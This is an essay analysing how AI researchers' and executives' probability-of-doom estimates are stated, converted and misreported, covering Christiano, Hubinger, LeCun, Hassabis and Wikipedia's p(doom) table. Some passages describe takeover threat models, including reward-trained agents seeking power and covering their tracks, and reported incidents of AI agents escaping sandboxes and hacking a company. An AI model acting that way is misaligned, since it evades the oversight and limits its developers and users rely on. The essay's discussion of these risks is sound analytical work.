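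Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years.

These three events overlap, so their probabilities can't be added. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, which turns the post into diagrams, includes his breakdown of the 46%. It consists of the 22% for takeover, another 9% for most people dying without a takeover (in a more destructive war, for example), and 15% for other permanent mistakes. His examples of these are "driving ourselves crazy", a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments. He also thought that takeover accounted for 11 of the 20 percentage points in which most people die. The rest follows by subtraction:

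| | AI takes over | AI does not take over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most humans die | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Most survive, but the future is permanently damaged | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Total | 22% | 24% | 46% |

Adding 22%, 20% and 46% would give 88%, but it would count the top left cell three times. The table places every takeover within the ten years. This is a small simplification, because Christiano told a reader that almost all of the takeover risk falls in that period.

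In more than half of his bad futures, then, most people are still alive ten years after the arrival of powerful AI. He used "most humans" to mean more than half, so even the 20% is not a probability of extinction. His probability that everyone dies in that period could not be above 20% and was probably well below it. Christiano himself labelled the 9% "additional extinction probability", but conceded that this was imprecise when a reader pointed it out. Wikipedia's footnote to his row also changes "most humans die" into human extinction, though it warns that the figures partly overlap.

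He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only his 15% guess, for the chance that AI systems built by humans take over, had much to do with his job. The other 7 points of his takeover figure are for AI that those systems go on to build. He didn't recommend that anyone defer to the 15%, and he "definitely" didn't recommend it for his other guesses.

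On 3 May, six days after the post, The Independent ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Rounding 46% up to 50% matters little for a number this rough. The word "doom" is more misleading, because many readers will take it to mean death, and Christiano's figure for most people dying was 20%. The headline also uses his estimate for the broadest outcome, which he had thought about only in passing. Some research papers have since cited the 50% as a probability of extinction.

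Christiano gave a second, quite different 50% in the discussion under his post, after a reader asked what would happen if nobody intervened. He replied that if people made no effort to avoid a takeover, the chance that AI built by humans would take over was about 50%, compared with 15% in the world as he expected it to be. If they went on making no effort indefinitely, he thought it might be 80 to 90%. His published estimates already allow for people trying to prevent disaster. Someone who sees only "Christiano, 50%" could take it for the chance of a ruined future, the chance of a takeover that nobody tries to stop, or the chance that everyone dies, for which he did not give 50%.

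### Christiano in 2026: a lower number and a graver warning

On 9 September 2026 Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he now saw "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents this as support for the researcher's warning of possible human extinction, and its summary line quotes him without a percentage.

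In a footnote, Christiano gave his all-things-considered estimate of the risk as 4% for the coming year and 15% for the coming three years. He added that the numbers expressed how big he thought the problem was and did not come from a precise model. They imply a higher annual risk after the first year. The chance of getting through the first year is 96% and through all three 85%, so the chance of getting through the last two, after surviving the first, is 0.85/0.96, or about 88.5%. That averages to a risk of almost 6% a year, about 1.5 times the first-year risk.

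Christiano's argument starts from OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to do all of the company's AI research within 18 months. He thinks it could take from several months to several years. The AI systems doing this research could then improve their successors, and he thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade has. He believes the result would be superintelligence. Developers currently train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead an agent to seek power and cover its tracks. Unless alignment becomes more robust, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and "then most people could die". The 4% and 15% are probabilities of losing control, with mass death as a possible consequence.

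Christiano has become more worried since 2023, but replacing the 50% in his row with this newer 15% would make him look much calmer. The old figure covered dystopias and collective madness as well as takeover, within ten years of someone building powerful AI. The new one covers loss of control by September 2029. The closest match from 2023 is his 15% for takeover by AI that humans build, which had no calendar date. He now expects that much risk within three years.

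In November, when Christiano spoke to Patel as a private citizen, he was asked how likely AI was to take over or disempower humanity in the next 6 to 12 months. He answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". A table could list this as "10%" next to the 4% from September, making the danger appear to have more than doubled in two months. But his estimate may not have changed, because someone who still believed 4% could have given the same answer. By subtraction, 4% is closer to 1% than to 10%, but small risks are usually compared by ratio. By that measure 4% is closer to 10%, since 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%.

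Christiano also told Patel that the risk was "significantly more than 10%" if developers went full speed ahead, taking no precautions that slowed them down. In that case, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Multiplying one third by a rough one half gives about 17%, which fits his answer. So his overall figure must assume some chance that developers slow down.

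### Altman and Hassabis: "above 0%"

Altman's row in Wikipedia's table cites MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a podcast from 1 October 2025 in which Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, interviewed him. The episode is advertised as an "unfiltered conversation" about the promises and perils of AI, including AI-driven warfare. A footnote in the table quotes Altman's answer as "Big enough to take seriously." The row does not show how Döpfner worded the question, so readers can't tell whether Altman was talking about extinction or a broader danger.

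An editor has turned Altman's "big enough to take seriously" into ">0%", which is accurate but far less informative. Nearly everyone on the list thinks the risk is above zero, and ">0%" is compatible with both LeCun's "<0.01%" and Eliezer Yudkowsky's ">95%". Altman's phrase at least rules out a risk he considers too small to bother with, though it is hard to say how small that would be. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of everyone's death amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000, and a reasonable person could take either seriously.

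Some of Altman's other remarks would produce very different entries in the lists. Shin (2023) quotes him as having once said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, "probably most likely" means more than 50%. Shin notes that he was at least partly joking, and compilers who ignored the line were right to do so. Altman also told StrictlyVC, a series of events for investors, that the worst case could be "lights out" for humanity, but this remark doesn't indicate how likely he thinks that is.

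In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released its model Astra, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He sounds more worried here than in his joke about great companies, but his tone is poor evidence that his probability had changed. He may have thought the risk had grown, or only that it was closer. He was also describing his own company's forthcoming products, so the warning also promotes them.

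Hassabis refused to give a number when Lex Fridman asked for his p(doom) in July 2025. "I don't have a P-Doom number," he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, explaining that a number would imply precision that isn't there. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering. He did not know how capable the technology would become, how fast it would take off or how controllable it would be. He wanted perhaps ten times as much research into defining and reducing the risks.

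Fridman had explained p(doom) as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. That could include a nuclear war with no AI involved, and it might leave out an AI that destroys civilisation on its own. Hassabis still answered the question as one about AI. When Fridman asked whether he worried more about people or about AI itself, Hassabis said the two dangers operated over different timescales and were equally important.

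The ">0%" in Wikipedia's column of probabilities comes from an earlier interview, which Hassabis gave to *Hard Fork* in February 2024. He took the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun as a sign that nobody knows, and he called it nonsense to put a probability on the risk. He also said that the risk was not zero and was worth researching carefully, and Wikipedia's footnote repeats the second point as "Worth researching really carefully".

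Hassabis's objection has some force. Christiano hedged his numbers heavily, and a newspaper still put one of them in a headline within a week. But Hassabis could have given a wide range, such as 1% to 50%, without claiming much precision. His refusal leaves the public unable to tell whether he is closer to Hinton or to LeCun, and his view matters because he runs one of the companies that would build the technology. He may have learned from Amodei's experience that journalists keep quoting a chief executive's percentage for years.

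### LeCun and the asteroid

Wikipedia lists LeCun at "<0.01%", dated 7 April 2024, with the footnote "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". It cites a TechRadar story whose headline is about another researcher, who thinks AI will end humanity, and Musk, who disagrees. A copy of the PauseAI list has much the same comment beside LeCun's name, "less likely than an asteroid". Someone most likely converted the asteroid comparison into a percentage, although LeCun may have given the number himself on another occasion.

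The figure of 0.01% is far too high for LeCun's comparison with an asteroid. An asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in any century is about one in a million, or 0.0001%. If LeCun meant that AI was less likely than this to wipe us out in the next century, the upper limit in his cell should be a hundred times lower. The comparison is also incomplete without a time period, because an impact on that scale is close to certain over a billion years, and "less likely than an asteroid" would then hardly rule anything out.

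His other dismissals are even harder to convert into a probability. In 2023 he called a "hard takeoff", in which AI very quickly far surpasses human ability, "utterly impossible". That rules out one route to catastrophe but not slower ones, including those in which people misuse AI. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. According to TechSpot, he answered, "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S." An entry from the same month in Longterm Wiki's online profile *Yann LeCun* lists his p(doom) as "~0%", with "high" confidence, but the remark TechSpot quotes contains no percentage.

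LeCun has not softened his position since. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview that Fortune published on 1 October 2026, he also discussed his new company, AMI Labs, and called Amodei "deluded". "Zero concerns" describes how he feels about the risk, and people often have no concerns about risks they know are above zero, such as being struck by lightning.

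LeCun also blamed leaky sandboxes for recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restrictions, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). Sandboxes are the closed environments in which developers run agents to limit what they can reach. Three weeks earlier, Christiano had cited recent incidents as evidence that agents may really try to undermine human control. The two explanations are compatible, because a faulty sandbox explains how an agent got out but not why it tried to, which is what worries Christiano. LeCun would presumably answer that better engineering can fix both. Their disagreement over whether such failures will stay fixable as AI improves probably accounts for much of the gap between their figures, but neither man's cell shows it.

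### What an editor adds

Turning words into a number can make an answer vaguer or more exact. Hassabis said "probably non-negligible", but ">0%" also covers negligible risks. LeCun compared two unlikely events, and "<0.01%" is more precise than what he said. Editors can also turn advice about confidence into a number. Wikipedia's 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, formerly a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, comes from a remark about how sure anyone should be.

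Small differences in how a remark is converted to a number can greatly change a group's estimate. LeCun's asteroid remark and his "zero concerns" might be recorded as 0.01%, 0.0001% or 0%. In an ordinary average with Bengio's 20% and Christiano's 50%, all three give about 23%. With the geometric mean of the odds (the cube root of their product), the group's estimate is instead 2.8%, 0.6% or, whatever the other two believe, exactly zero. The person who chooses LeCun's number would then have more influence on the result than Bengio or Christiano.

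A probability of zero also can't be revised. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, it stays at zero whatever the evidence. Someone who starts at 0.01%, or odds of 1 to 9,999, can still move. If they see evidence that is a thousand times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it is safe, their odds become 1,000 to 9,999, or about 9%. LeCun is a scientist and would presumably change his mind if the evidence were strong enough, so "0%" would probably misrepresent him more seriously than "<0.01%" does.

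Leaving out people who don't state a percentage avoids invented numbers but makes the list less representative. Bengio and Christiano alone average 35%, and adding LeCun lowers this to 23%. Altman and Hassabis can't be included unless someone guesses what they meant. If both meant 1%, the average of all five is about 14%, and if both meant 20%, it is 22%. A list limited to people who state a percentage would therefore show a higher average than either guess produces, and it would omit the heads of two of the leading AI companies.

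A compiler could instead print "no number given; 'definitely non-zero'" for Hassabis and "less likely than an asteroid" for LeCun, with links to the interviews where available. Nobody could sort or average such a column, but readers would see that Hassabis had refused the question and that LeCun had dismissed it, which they can't learn from ">0%" and "<0.01%".

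## Evan Hubinger's post of September 2026 and how it was retold

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. He named both an outcome and a deadline, which few people on the lists have done. Even so, within about a week some writers had changed the figure to 10%, moved the deadline to 2030 or credited the estimate to someone else.

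### Two posts, 83 minutes apart

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In a series of posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Most headlines drew on the post in which he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

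Coxon was describing what other people think, and he gave no probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 60% can both agree that AI "could" kill everyone.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces both men's posts, with timestamps 83 minutes apart. Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and added, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

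In a follow-up post, which Gaydio quotes, Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence from recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a smarter successor. He said this was "happening faster than we thought". Gulf Daily News noted that he did not explain how such a system would kill everyone.

Other researchers joined in without giving a figure. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he didn't know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction", but he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a path between all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Taken literally, that is gloomier than Hubinger's post, since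 people don't usually call an outcome lucky if it has a nine-in-ten chance, but Wolfe was counting every way AI could go badly.

### What the post settles and what it leaves open

Hubinger's figure can be compared with other forecasts because he gave a specific outcome, "kill all humans", and a specific period, the next decade, which ends in September 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median probability of 2% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's estimate is more than five times as high, even though it is for extinction and allows 14 fewer years, so he clearly disagrees with the median expert on that panel. Dario Amodei's 25% can't be compared in this way because he never said what would count.

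The next morning, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, made a looser comparison, with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan calls the second figure close to Hubinger's, but mentions no deadline for it, and it covers outcomes that people might survive. If both questions were about the same disasters, the second answer should also have been no higher than the first, because a disaster caused by loss of control can't be more likely than a disaster from any cause. Even trained researchers' answers seem to depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

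Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower limit, so it is consistent with both 11% and 70%. But someone who believed 70% would be unlikely to write ">10%", so he probably had in mind a number not very far above 10%.

Hubinger stated no conditions, so the natural reading is an overall forecast that already allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in time. Readers can use the follow-up post to calculate the risk he assigns once superintelligence arrives. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, and he thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving within the decade, he must put that risk at more than 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. If he thinks its arrival is only 50% likely, he must put the risk at more than 20%.

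Hubinger's phrase "I personally" separates his view from Anthropic's, and NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* reminded readers that this was not an official company estimate. The phrase doesn't show whether he had adjusted his view towards his colleagues'. They hold similar opinions, so any such adjustment might have changed the figure very little.

It counts in Hubinger's favour that he chose both the figure and the words around it, whereas Lina Khan and Geoffrey Hinton were answering interviewers. But he was writing a short post to back up a colleague on the evening of a dramatic resignation, which isn't the setting for a careful forecast.

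### How the figure changed

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, drops the "greater than" sign from Hubinger's estimate and reports a flat 10% in the headline and opening sentence. This presents his lower bound as his best guess. The opening sentence also adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which appears in neither of his posts. Such a condition can change an estimate a great deal. Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one. If 10% were Hubinger's estimate of the risk without safeguards, his overall estimate would be lower than 10%, but he had said it was higher. Maxwell's article quotes his actual words further down.

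The deadline changed in the retelling because Coxon and Hubinger had used similar phrases for different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" means the next ten years. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its text but "within the decade" in the line under its headline, which many people would take to mean by 2030. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted both men correctly. But it introduced Hubinger's figure by saying that he and others worry about "this scenario", meaning Coxon's, so a hurried reader could easily attach the 10% to Coxon's earlier date.

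The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. It drops Hubinger's "above" and attributes the claim to Coxon, who had given no number. The article itself attributes each statement to the right person. A Chinese report of Hinton's BBC interview that week made the same mistake about who had given the 10%.

Even Shendruk, who criticizes the number, gets the date wrong. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's post word for word, then a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

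The earlier deadline makes the claim much stronger. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% over ten years comes to about 4.4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 comes to about 22% over the full ten years. Hubinger may not think the risk is constant. He called it low for present models and said that self-improvement was coming faster than expected, so he might place most of the danger before 2030 or most of it after. He gave no figure for 2030, and one can't be worked out from his post.

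Some retellings made the warning milder. Axios opened one article by saying that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, a phrase that would also describe a one-in-a-billion chance. PBS reported that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, whereas Coxon had written about the people building AI in general, and about everyone's death.

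CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the lower limit in its headline but left out the decade. The headline also merges two separate statements: Hubinger first said that AI could kill everyone, and then said how likely he thought this was to happen. Read literally, the headline gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, an ability it might never use, though few readers will have read it that way.

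Several retellings changed who said what. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attributes to Coxon a claim that he had reported as the belief of others. TechSpot (2026) gives Hubinger's figure and deadline correctly, but seems to credit Coxon with Marks's remarks about the next few years and about senior employees being the most concerned. Axios combines the statements of Coxon, Hubinger and Marks into a single warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", a deadline that only Coxon had used.

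Of the retellings, Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* went furthest. Newport, a computer scientist, quotes Hubinger in full, but his title turns one employee's fear into a threat by the company. He argues that Anthropic is knowingly building something its own staff consider a weapon of mass destruction. That is a serious charge, but a threat implies intent to do harm, and Hubinger was describing an accident that he is trying to prevent.

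TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese brief of two short paragraphs, includes the 10% lower limit, the ten-year period, the low risk from present models, the worry about self-improvement and the lack of a plan, so lack of space doesn't explain the changes in other reports. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) is nearly as complete. By contrast, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), a headline from the Alaskan radio station 650 KENI, replaces the number and the ten-year period with "Soon".

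| Where | Chance | Deadline | Whose view | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Above 10% | Ten years | Hubinger | – |
| TMTPost | Above 10% | Ten years | Hubinger | None |
| Maxwell, headline and opening | 10% | Ten years in the headline | Hubinger | Adds "without proper safeguards" |
| CBS News, headline | Above 10% | None | An Anthropic researcher | "Could" inside the probability |
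| Shendruk | Above 10% | 2030 | Hubinger | None |
| Chen, headline | 10% | 2030 | Coxon | None |
| Axios, opening | "Non-zero" | Ten years | "AI researchers" | None |
| 650 KENI, headline | None | "Soon" | An Anthropic researcher | None |

Nearly all the mistakes are in headlines, summaries and opening lines, and several of the articles give the correct version further down. People who compile lists often work from headlines, and anyone who relied on Chen's headline would add an entry for a man who never gave an estimate.

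Reports also disagreed on the day of the resignation, though this does not affect the ten-year forecast. Nolan put it on Monday and Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* put it on Sunday, but 8 September was a Tuesday.

### How many people saw it

Axios reported on 9 September that Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views on X, and in another article that day it put the figure at more than 115 million. On 10 September Axios reported 142 million views, and that afternoon Forlini put the number at more than 150 million.

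These totals probably belong to the first post of Coxon's thread, in which he announced his resignation and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Zeteo's article, also from 10 September, shows 24.1 million views for the post about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade and 40.2 million for Hubinger's reply, which endorsed that post and gave a percentage. The reply therefore seems to have reached more people. Views can exceed the number of people reached, since one person can see a post several times. Chen nevertheless wrote that Coxon's post had reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote of over 100 million "accounts".

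In Fortune, Lichtenberg compares the reaction with the response to earlier departures. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and his complaint that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million views in 48 hours. Both men were at least as qualified as Coxon to judge the danger.

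Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference. By September 2026 large majorities of Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and over the summer an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon or Hubinger was right. Hubinger's prompt agreement is evidence only that Coxon had described his colleagues' beliefs fairly.

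### What Coxon and Anthropic said next

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported an interview that Coxon gave the next day. He said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still had shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. "The word doom is kind of silly," he said, and pointed out that industry leaders were on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction". He told CNN that he was scared of AI that makes itself more intelligent, not of what models can do now. He gave no percentage in the remarks that Axios and Zeteo quote.

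Anthropic had issued no response to the resignation when The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. According to Maxwell, Anthropic had said in its August safety report that there was a low risk of highly capable AI doing research by itself and causing a catastrophe, but that it was less confident of this than before. Hubinger's posts don't contradict that rating, because he too called the present risk low and his 10% is about systems that don't exist yet.

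### Should insiders give numbers at all?

Gold (2026), an engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage suggests knowledge nobody has. Gold says most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, will take it as an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold notes that epidemiologists during the pandemic, by contrast, could study infected populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Gold calls Hubinger's statement "wildly irresponsible" and would like people at AI companies to explain the dangers without a figure.

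Gold also complains that Hubinger finished college only in 2019. But Hinton, who has worked on neural networks since the 1970s, gives much the same figure and calls such estimates a wild guess. Inexperience can't be the main problem, because even experienced researchers have no past cases to learn from.

By Gold's account, Bryan Cantrill, another engineer, thinks it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear like this among the public. That objection would apply equally to Coxon's post, which contains no number. It also depends on the fear being baseless, because someone who sincerely believes a product may kill everyone has good reason to alarm people.

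Shendruk contrasts the figure with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a century of flight records. She argues that averaging experts' guesses only makes "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Her best evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. Informed people would not disagree this much if the available facts settled the matter even roughly.

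Harford doubts that the number would be useful even if it were right. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They never seriously asked whether that power would come from mainframes, laptops or game consoles, so even a perfect forecast could still have left them making the wrong product. Likewise, a government that knew the risk was 10% would not know whether to worry most about a laboratory accident, a stolen model or a war.

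It is hard to reject estimates of catastrophe without making one. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls estimating annihilation "useless", then puts the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing", which is itself an estimate, though it could cover a wide range of values. He credits Hubinger for writing "kill all humans", because people often mean very different things by "existential risk".

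The best argument for giving a number is that words can hide a disagreement. Gold writes that "of course AI poses serious risks", and Hubinger would agree. If both had stopped there, readers couldn't tell that Hubinger thinks everyone has at least a one-in-ten chance of dying within ten years. Harford, despite his doubts, describes how experts escape blame by saying that a crisis "may soon" come, and Gold concedes that probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs. A number also makes misquotation easier to catch. Anyone can compare "10% by 2030" with Hubinger's post and see that it is wrong, but it takes an argument to show that "threaten human life" understates "kill us all".

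The Next Web stresses that Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, not a measurement, and finds it newsworthy because the person whose job is to solve the problem was willing to state it under his own name. On this view, the 10% is fairly strong evidence of what Hubinger believes, since almost any company official would say "serious risk". Axios adds that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", while outsiders hear it as they would the odds of a plane crash. If Hubinger meant it as shorthand, saying so would have prevented much of the confusion.

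The critics are right that no data favour 10% over 3% or 30%, and that Hubinger's job title gives the figure more authority than the evidence does. But they haven't shown that the risk is small. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about machines that nobody has built, and a low estimate needs as much evidence as a high one. The critics' opponents make a good case that a percentage conveys a belief more exactly than an adjective does, but the belief can still be mistaken.

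Hubinger's post is more open to criticism for its lack of reasons than for its percentage. Forlini similarly criticizes Coxon for giving the public and regulators no specific examples to act on. Yoshua Bengio gave some of the inputs behind his 20%, and Hubinger could have done the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thinks there is a 60% chance of self-improving superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that alignment then fails, and a 50% chance that such a failure kills everyone. The product is 12%, which fits his post. A reader who puts the chance of alignment failing at 10% and accepts the other two numbers gets 3%, and both would know they disagree about alignment.

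## The Wikipedia table of p(doom) values

The table in Wikipedia's article on p(doom) listed 39 people in alphabetical order on 5 December 2026. Each row gives a name, a percentage, a reference and usually a date. The "Notes" column only describes who the person is. Editors put any details about the outcome, deadline or conditions in footnotes at the bottom of the article, and only 13 rows have a footnote that explains the figure.

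### Who gets a row

The table includes heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton. It also includes the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the statistician Nate Silver, the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the political live streamer Destiny, and a software engineer known as 15. According to the table's descriptions, four of the 39 people listed work at Anthropic and one works at OpenAI.

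The article doesn't state a rule for inclusion. In practice, editors seem to add people they consider well known once they can link to a percentage. They don't require expertise in AI, and at least once they accepted a negative probability, which is impossible. A copy from March 2026 ends with Roko Mijic, who came up with the Roko's basilisk thought experiment, at "-60%–-50%". The row cites a post in which Mijic wrote "My P(doom) is negative 50%", perhaps as a joke, or perhaps to claim that AI makes other disasters less likely. The row is no longer in the table.

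Appearing on podcasts also helps a person get into the table. Fifteen rows cite a podcast or another recorded conversation, and four of those cite *Doom Debates*, whose host, Liron Shapira, debates p(doom) with guests. According to the title of Destiny's episode, he raised his p(doom) at the end, so the 5% listed for him is his estimate at one moment in a conversation during which he was changing his mind.

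The people in the table are not a fair sample of AI researchers. The article reports a 2023 survey in which researchers estimated the chance that AI leads to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The table's median is 20% and its mean is about 36%, if one takes the middle of each range, treats limits such as ">80%" as exact, uses Hinton's lower figure and leaves out the two rows that read only ">0%". Some of the gap may come from rows with no deadline, since a longer period allows more time for disaster. But ten of the 39 people are above 50%, and a more likely explanation is that interviewers and editors take a particular interest in people with alarming views.

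### What the footnotes add

Nine rows have no date: Lina Khan, David Krueger, MacAskill, Elon Musk, Newton, Roose, Emmett Shear, Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Editors could date at least six of them using the publication dates of the sources already cited.

Only six rows have a footnote that gives a time horizon or a condition for the estimate:

| Person | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|
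| 15 | By 2100 | – |
| Paul Christiano | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Evan Hubinger | Ten years from 2026 | – |
| Geoffrey Irving | – | Someone creates superintelligence |
| Holden Karnofsky | – | AI arrives in a particular scenario |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 100 years | – |

The footnote for Yoshua Bengio also mentions a decade, but only for the arrival of human-level AI.

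The most precise of these is for 15. It defines the figure of under 1% as the probability that AI will have made humans extinct by 2100, and adds that 15's estimate already accounts for human efforts to prevent this. Grady Booch, a software engineer listed at "c. 0%", has a footnote that compares the risk to that of all the oxygen in his room moving into a corner and suffocating him. That risk is effectively zero, so the editors lost little by turning his words into a number.

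### Shane Legg's answer from 2011

The table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, at "c. 5–50%" and dates his answer 23 May 2025, but he wrote it in 2011. The article's reference dates the source to 17 May 2011 and records that an editor retrieved it on 23 May 2025. Someone must have put the retrieval date in the table, which makes the answer look 14 years newer than it is.

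Legg was replying to Alexander Kruel, who emailed AI researchers a list of questions to learn their views on the risks from AI and to draw their attention to those risks. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, which collects the replies, now calls the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out".

Kruel had asked for the probability of "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI". An explanatory line put this in symbols:

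P(negative consequences | badly done AI) = ?

It defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering. Legg replied that the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For the one-year version, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

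Legg's answer therefore has a clear outcome, a deadline and a condition, which most figures in the table lack, but his row shows none of them. The condition could change the number a great deal. Someone who accepted his range and saw a one-in-four chance of AI being badly done would put the overall risk at 1.25 to 12.5%, excluding any danger from well-made AI. Legg may not have kept to Kruel's condition, though, because he didn't repeat the words "badly done" and introduced the one-year limit himself.

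That limit leaves out slower disasters, such as an AI taking three years to get rid of humanity. Legg told Kruel that once human-level AI existed, its human developers would probably be the ones to make it significantly smarter, and that it would then be likely to improve itself. He did not know how fast this would happen. He also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered disease, so his estimate for the whole century may well have been higher than the one in the table.

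Two other people have almost the same entry. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is listed at "5-50%", with a footnote saying that the figure depends on the definition of doom and covers all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. His range therefore spans several definitions, whereas Legg was expressing ignorance about one narrow outcome. Shear, who was briefly the interim head of OpenAI, is listed at "5–50%" with no date or footnote, so his range could be of either kind.

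The row combines a recent date with Legg's present job title, which makes it look as though a senior Google scientist put the risk as high as 50% in 2025. He may still hold that view. When Google was setting up an internal ethics board, a LessWrong user wanted to ask him whether his opinion had changed since 2011, but Legg replied that the company was not doing any media at the time.

### Other dates that don't belong to the figure

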